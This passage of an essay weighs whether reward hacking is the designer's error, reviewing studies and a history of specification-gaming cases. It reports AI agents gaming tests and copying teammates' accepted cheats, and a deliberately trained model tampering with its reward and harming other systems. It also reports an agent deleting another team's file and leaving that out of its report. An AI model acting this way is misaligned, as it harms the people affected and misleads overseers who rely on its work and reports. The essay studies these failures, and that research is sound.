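|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small gaps near the top mean little because each figure has a large margin of error. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large for any plausible margin of error to explain. Two Google models also differ by more than 50 percentage points, so the loophole alone does not determine whether an agent uses it.

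AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and it thinks the details of training largely shape how often a model cheats.

An agent's surroundings also affect whether it cheats, even when the model stays the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, which could see what their teammates had submitted. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% followed when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. When Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, nearly every agent copied it if it was labelled as accepted, and most still copied it if it was labelled as rejected.

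The effect carried over to a new problem with no submissions to copy, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. So an agent can pick up the habit from other agents without further training, and whoever runs the team may be able to prevent this by controlling what the agents see.

### The error one level up

Developers have begun to judge a model's conduct separately from the flaw that allowed it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that its models had acted in misaligned ways in several incidents, even though a human misconfiguration had made the incidents possible.

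A defender of the designer's-error view can accept this judgment and still hold the developer at fault. If a model games tests because training rewarded it for doing so, somebody wrote the faulty tests used in training. The designer's error is then in the tasks where the model learned to cheat, rather than in the task where it later cheated. This differs from goal misgeneralisation, where the reward in training was correct.

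The developer's own account gives this reply considerable support. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that flawed training environments, where a model can cheat or can't succeed without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. By the spring of 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from exploits to broken tasks. Human reviewers had also dismissed some automatic warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

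These are recognisable mistakes by people who could have acted differently. To study the effects such mistakes can have, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with known or suspected loopholes. In simulations, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward and to take harmful actions against other systems to succeed at a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

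The comparison before and after training is good evidence that exploitable rewards can cause wider misconduct. We can't infer from it how much they contribute in ordinary training, because Anthropic chose the 80 environments for their flaws. The company says cheating in training is not the only cause of such problems, and it found that other training aimed at good conduct can substantially reduce the habit.

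Even where the reply is right about the cause, it loses some of the original view's usefulness. An engineer who saw the office robot run its battery flat could find the faulty number and change it. When a language model rigs Alice's tests, the fault may lie in any one of many training environments that have nothing to do with her program. Closing the hole in her tests is worthwhile, but it won't change the model's tendency to rig tests.

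It is also unclear whether the model has learned a few tricks or a general tendency to pursue whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the general tendency reward-seeking and try to measure it, since a model can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Removing one faulty test might stop a model from using a particular trick without making it any less reward-seeking.

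As with the simpler agents, blaming the developer is informative only if the critic names a choice that a competent developer would have made differently. Dismissing a correct warning about a faulty environment would count. Failing to foresee in 2024 that rigged tests could lead to sabotage probably wouldn't, although a developer who ignored that possibility today would have much less excuse.

### Cause, prevention and responsibility

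Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: what caused the exploit, who could have prevented it, and whom to hold responsible. An example Faisal takes from Gray Swan's tests helps separate them. An agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Locking the file would have prevented the agent from deleting it, and a more careful model would probably have left it alone even unlocked. The missing lock and the model's carelessness were therefore both causes, and there is no sensible way to divide the blame between them by percentage. Suppose that closing every loophole in Gray Swan's scenarios would reduce cheating to zero. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, this would remove all 62.8 percentage points of cheating. Replacing the model with GPT-6.2 Astra and leaving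 the loopholes open would remove 62 points, so the two shares would add up to almost 200%.

The owner of the store could have prevented the deletion by locking the file, the company by buying a different model, and the developer by training this one better. Closing a known loophole is usually the easiest remedy. But the owner can protect only against the dangers she thinks of, while better training also helps with tasks that nobody has examined.

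Somebody could also have monitored the agent as it worked. METR (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that use. Simple exploits may need no such reasoning, which could be why AISI so often found none. AISI considers training models not to cheat a more fundamental remedy than monitoring, but doubts it will be easy.

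Neither answer by itself settles who is responsible. If a shop assistant steals from an unlocked till, most people blame the assistant more than the owner, because the assistant knew that stealing was wrong. A model that understands its instructions may be a different case, because its developer may have spent months rewarding it for similar behavior, while the shop owner never paid the assistant for earlier thefts. A model also can't replace the lost file or compensate the team that needed it, so even if it is retrained, somebody else has to pay for the damage.

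The bigger change is that Alice, as the user of a finished language model, chose none of the rewards that trained it. In the earlier examples she chose the reward, the environment and often the algorithm, so there was hardly anyone else to blame. If she said clearly what she wanted and left an ordinary gap in her tests, it would be harsh to call the exploit her error, and the case against the model's developer is stronger.

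The designer's wording can still make her partly responsible. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate do it. Someone who gives that instruction has described passing the tests as enough, so she has less reason to complain when an agent treats it as enough.

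## Did blaming the designer keep loopholes out of research?

Companies and government institutes now publish figures on how often AI models cheat. Twenty years ago, a researcher whose agent found a loophole was more likely to change the reward, start again and perhaps mention the episode in a paper about something else. One explanation is that the designer's-error view held the subject back, because it treated a loophole as only a mistake by the person using the algorithm and therefore not as a research topic.

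Many researchers plainly saw loopholes as designers' mistakes. When their simulated cyclist rode in circles, Randløv and Alstrøm blamed their own reward and concluded that such rewards need very careful design. It is much harder to establish that researchers left loopholes unstudied because of this view.

Direct evidence would be a researcher who left an exploit out of their work, or a referee who rejected a paper about one, on the grounds that the reward was wrong. Weaker evidence would be a pattern in which researchers regularly patched exploits without analysing them, and interest grew only after the designer's-error view had become less common. That pattern would make the view a plausible cause of the neglect, but less so if people who held it studied loopholes anyway, or if a related field without the reward hypothesis neglected them just as much.

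### The robot that reversed along the line

Sutton and Barto describe a common practice in which a designer whose agent learns the wrong thing adjusts the reward and tries again. This gives some support to the claim that blaming the designer kept loopholes out of research. Papers normally report the reward that worked, so the only trace of a loophole found this way is a better reward. But this would hide loopholes whether or not researchers blamed the designer.

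One such case did get into print. In *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew (2004) examined whether robots built from Lego kits were suitable for teaching the subject. The robot ran the Sarsa algorithm on board to learn two tasks, with differing results.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a list compiled by the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, describes a robot that had to follow a path. It had three actions (turn left, turn right and move forward) and earned reward for staying on the track. The obvious way to do this was to drive forward and follow the bends, but the robot could also creep backwards by alternating left and right turns. It learned to drive along the first straight stretch, zigzag back and repeat, so it never had to take the bend.

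The robot got more reward by going back and forth on the straight section than by following the whole path. Suppose, for example, that it gets a reward of 1 for each step on the track. It then averages 1 per step on the straight section, but only 0.9 on the whole path if it loses the track on one step in ten.

The robot's sensors were too limited for a reward based on its location, so the fix was an extra reward for choosing the forward action. With a bonus of 0.5, a robot that zigzags backwards on 80% of its steps averages a reward of 1.1 per step. One that follows the path and moves forward on 60% of its steps averages 1.2, so following the path is now better. The textbook advises against this kind of bonus because it specifies how to reach the goal, but the alternative it recommends needed a sensor the robot didn't have.

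The case fits the historical claim only loosely. The loophole appeared in a paper by Vamplew about teaching, and the University of Tasmania's record lists the paper's research objective as "Education and Training". That purpose can explain why the loophole appeared where it did, whatever anyone thought about blame. Vamplew also discussed why the two tasks had turned out differently, rather than fixing the loophole without comment. He later returned to the robot in a 2017 paper on aligning AI with human goals, and he led the 2021 reply arguing that a single reward is not enough.

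Krakovna's list credits Vamplew himself as the source of the example. If he had not supplied it, few people would have looked for a loophole in a six-page conference paper on Lego. Nobody knows how many similar cases remain unnoticed in old papers, or how many were never written up.

### What roboticists knew by 2013

Some researchers had meanwhile responded to bad rewards with theory. The bicycle and soccer loopholes led to the shaping theorem of 1999, and inverse reinforcement learning followed a year later. The shaping work is the better counterexample, because its authors called the loopholes "bugs" and studied them anyway. Inverse reinforcement learning is weaker evidence of interest in loopholes, because researchers also had other reasons to develop it, such as modelling how animals and people behave.

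By 2013 loopholes were familiar enough to appear in a survey. In *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, Kober, Bagnell and Peters listed goal specification as one of the subject's four "curses", along with the number of dimensions a robot has to deal with, the cost of trials on real hardware, and inaccurate models of the world.

Their wording partly supports both sides. They called goal specification "often underestimated", which suggests that colleagues were not paying it enough attention. But they also called learning algorithms "notorious for exploiting the reward function" in ways the designer had not anticipated, which suggests that researchers had already noticed the problem.

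However, they give exploits only one sentence and one example. Most of their discussion is about the difficulty of rewarding a robot often enough for it to learn. A table tennis robot rewarded only for winning matches might wear out before it won one. They also discuss trade-offs, such as hitting the ball very hard, which may win points but damage the robot.

In the example, a robot has to keep bouncing a ball on a racket. If the reward depends partly on how close the ball is to the desired highest point, the robot may lift the racket and keep the ball resting on it. A ball that bounces to the desired 60 centimetres above the racket has an average height of 40 centimetres during its flight, which is 20 below the target. A robot that holds the ball still 10 centimetres below the target therefore keeps the ball closer on average than one that bounces it perfectly.

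Kober and colleagues recommended shaping, rather than concluding that designers should simply take more care. They also described inverse reinforcement learning as a promising alternative to writing rewards by hand, and reported its use on outdoor vehicles, robot arms and four-legged robots. So, at least in robotics, people were researching reward design before "reward hacking" became a standard safety topic.

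### Reward hacking becomes a safety problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, listed reward hacking among five research problems and illustrated it with a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up might make messes to clean. If a designer noticed that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and rewarded it for using bleach, the robot might waste bleach.

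Each of these rewards is a mistake that somebody could correct. But Amodei and colleagues took the number of such cases across different domains as evidence that reward hacking "may be a deep and general problem", and they expected it to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. Their inference is compatible with blaming the designer, because a kind of mistake that many competent people make still needs an explanation.

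Safety researchers had also done some work on the subject before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper cites theoretical work on wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, and a demonstration of reward hacking in a model environment.

The best-known example came six months later. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Amodei described an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and had put the game in an internal benchmark for comparing learning systems.

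The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored about 20% more on average than human players. A benchmark that recorded only the score would have counted this as better than human performance, and someone had to watch the boat to notice the problem.

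Clark and Amodei blamed the reward in their title and introduced the case as one of misspecification, but they treated this as a reason for research. They wrote that designers often find it hard or impossible to state exactly what they want, so they settle for imperfect measures that are easy to take. Besides careful reward design, they proposed learning from human demonstrations, using human feedback, and training on many games so that an agent could infer that the goal of a race is to finish. They warned that an agent trained on many games might carry a wrong lesson from one game to another. For example, an agent used to small penalties for leaving the road might underestimate the danger in a more serious setting.

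A year later DeepMind made this kind of failure easier to measure. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of small test environments, each with a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent does what the researchers intended. They call a task a specification problem if the hidden score differs from the reward, and a robustness problem if the two are the same. In the boat race, a hidden score for finishing would have been low while the reward was high. The hidden score gave researchers a number to improve in cases that an ordinary benchmark would have recorded as successes.

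The designer's-error view persisted in this research. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says that improving the reward model can in principle solve exploits of a badly specified reward. It classifies tampering separately because a tampering agent bypasses or changes the model. Its research programme was thus partly an attempt to help designers avoid specifying rewards badly.

### Twenty years between editions

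The two editions of Sutton and Barto's textbook show how the place of reward loopholes in the field changed. The 1998 edition already warned students about loopholes, advising designers to reward a chess program for winning and not for taking pieces. But the warning appeared in a short passage on goals and rewards, and the book had no separate section on reward design or safety. It ended with case studies in areas such as backgammon, lift control and job scheduling.

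The 2018 edition kept the chess advice, and its final chapter, on the frontiers of the field, has a new section on designing reward signals. The section covers rewards that come too rarely, shaping, inverse reinforcement learning and automated searches for better rewards. The chapter closes with the discussion of Wiener and of agents that find dangerous ways to earn reward.

The first edition said little about how to write a reward, so a reader could easily have concluded that this was the user's job. That is as close as the textbook comes to supporting the historical claim. But an introductory book mainly about algorithms has other reasons to leave out reward design, and much of the relevant research did not yet exist.

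The later edition counts against a strong version of the claim. In it, Sutton and Barto still separate the designer's job from the algorithm's, but they treat the designer's job as unfinished research. This edition, which appeared after the safety papers, is also where they describe designers adjusting rewards by trial and error. The account therefore describes common practice and is not an instruction that shaped the field in the 1990s.

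### One behaviour, two verdicts

The DeepMind essay *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to explaining how the designer's-error view could have kept loopholes out of research. Its main example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block over instead of lifting it.

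If the blocks are the same size, the bottom face of a stacked red block is one block above the table. A red block turned upside down on the table has its bottom face on top, at the same height. Both results therefore earn the same reward, and flipping the block is much easier than stacking it.

Krakovna and colleagues judge this behaviour in two ways. Someone developing learning algorithms uses the task to test whether the agent can achieve the objective it was given, so whether it used a loophole is "unimportant", and an ingenious exploit is even a good sign. For someone who wants the blocks stacked, the same behaviour is a failure, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to misspecification of the task "rather than any flaw in the RL [reinforcement learning] algorithm".

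If most researchers in a field are developing algorithms, the first way of judging would lead them to overlook loopholes without anyone deciding that the subject wasn't worth studying. This explanation is plausible, but the essay dates from 2020 and includes no testimony from earlier researchers that they reasoned this way.

The authors also considered loopholes the designer's error, but they still studied them. They had collected around 60 examples, and they called for research on specifying tasks and on agents that correct a designer's false assumptions. They admitted that nobody has an objective way to separate loopholes from welcome surprises. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo astonished human experts with move 37, which proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. The same search for unexpected solutions also produced the flipped block.

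Putting the main cases in order shows what changed:

| Year | Case | What the reward or task got wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Cyclist rides in circles | No penalty for driving away | A better reward, then a theorem |
| 2004 | Lego robot reverses | No reward for progress | A bonus for moving forward |
| 2013 | Robot holds the ball up | Closeness counted without bouncing | Shaping, inverse reinforcement learning |
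| 2016 | Boat circles a lagoon | Points did not require finishing | Proposals for learning the goal |
| 2020 | Robot arm flips a block | Height did not require stacking | A call for general principles |

Researchers' diagnosis of loopholes stayed much the same while their response became more ambitious. The people who brought loopholes into safety research still located the fault in the reward, which suggests that the designer's-error view was not the main obstacle. If it had been, we would expect interest to have grown as the view declined. The view may still have slowed research throughout, but some other change is needed to explain why interest grew when it did.

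Researchers also still write brief practical notes about loopholes. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports in an appendix that language models trained on programming tasks found the answers in the project's saved history or in spare copies of the code. The researchers removed the leaked material and protected the test files. A short note followed by a patch may just be the sensible way to finish a paper about something else. It is poor evidence that a field refuses to study loopholes, since reward hacking had by then been a recognised research problem for ten years.

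### Weak learners, harmless games and high scores

One rival explanation is that early algorithms were too weak to find many loopholes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification, while a poorer one misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. The experiments with larger traffic agents, described earlier, showed that this can happen.

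The dates in *Specification Gaming Examples* are consistent with this. In one copy of the list, 19 of the first 52 entries cite an original source from before 2015. Only three of those 19 (the cyclist, the soccer player and Vamplew's robot) involve reinforcement learning, compared with at least 20 of the other 33. But the list is not a random sample, because people volunteered examples or took them from earlier collections. Reinforcement learning also grew enormously after 2015.

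Weakness is also not a complete explanation, because a weak learner can find a loophole if the loophole is easier than the task. Vamplew's robot found one with three actions and a small on-board computer. *Kevin* (2025) describes the same problem in language models trained to write fast programs for graphics chips. A small model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on. The researchers explain that when a model can't write a correct program itself, copies may be the only attempts that earn any reward.

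A common training method makes this worse by scoring each attempt against others at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If one attempt in 16 earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful attempt scores about 3.9. If eight of the 16 succeed, each of them scores 1. An exploit found in only one attempt therefore influences training nearly four times as much as each success in a group with eight.

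*Kevin* switched to a stronger model. This reduced the copying, but the model still left the hardest parts of some programs untouched, so *Kevin* also tightened the checks. Early learners may well have missed intricate loopholes, but they had many chances to find simple ones.

Twelve of the 19 older examples on the list come from another field, artificial evolution, in which a program breeds many candidate designs and keeps those with the highest scores. In 1994, for instance, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed, and some evolved to be very tall and fall over. Sims changed the environment so that taller creatures started farther from their target.

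Researchers in artificial evolution had plenty of loopholes and no reward hypothesis, yet it was 2018 before Lehman and colleagues gathered many of the stories into one paper. So the reward hypothesis probably wasn't necessary for the neglect. The broader habit of blaming the designer could still have contributed, because that field had its own version of it in the rule "you get what you select for".

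Another possibility is that researchers paid little attention to the exploits because they did no harm. Clark and Amodei called the boat's behaviour harmless and amusing in a video game. Roboticists, who could lose expensive hardware, were complaining by 2013 that people underestimated goal specification. Their complaint fits this explanation, but it may also have arisen because they had to write their own rewards, whereas a video game comes with a score.

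In 2016, some researchers came to expect more harm from future systems, although the boat was still in a game and actual harm had not suddenly increased. Krakovna and colleagues connect failures in simulation to future harm when they discuss a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Designers still make false assumptions about the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs. For example, the designer of a traffic system might assume that its routing software has no security holes.

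Benchmark incentives are the most convincing rival explanation and the hardest to separate from the designer's-error view. A researcher comparing algorithms on a game takes the score as given and gets credit for a higher one. A loophole raises the score, so neither the researcher nor a competitor has much reason to investigate it. Researchers could ignore loopholes for this reason without having any opinion about who made a mistake. But they count a high score as success because they treat maximising the given reward as the algorithm's whole job, and that same assumption makes loopholes the designer's responsibility.

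The published cases therefore show that blaming the designer did not keep loopholes out of research altogether. It may still have let people who worked on algorithms leave the problem to somebody else. Papers rarely explain why their authors did not pursue a side issue. Old referee reports, or interviews with people who patched exploits in the 1990s and 2000s, might show whether researchers thought the problem was uninteresting, harmless, rare or not theirs to solve.
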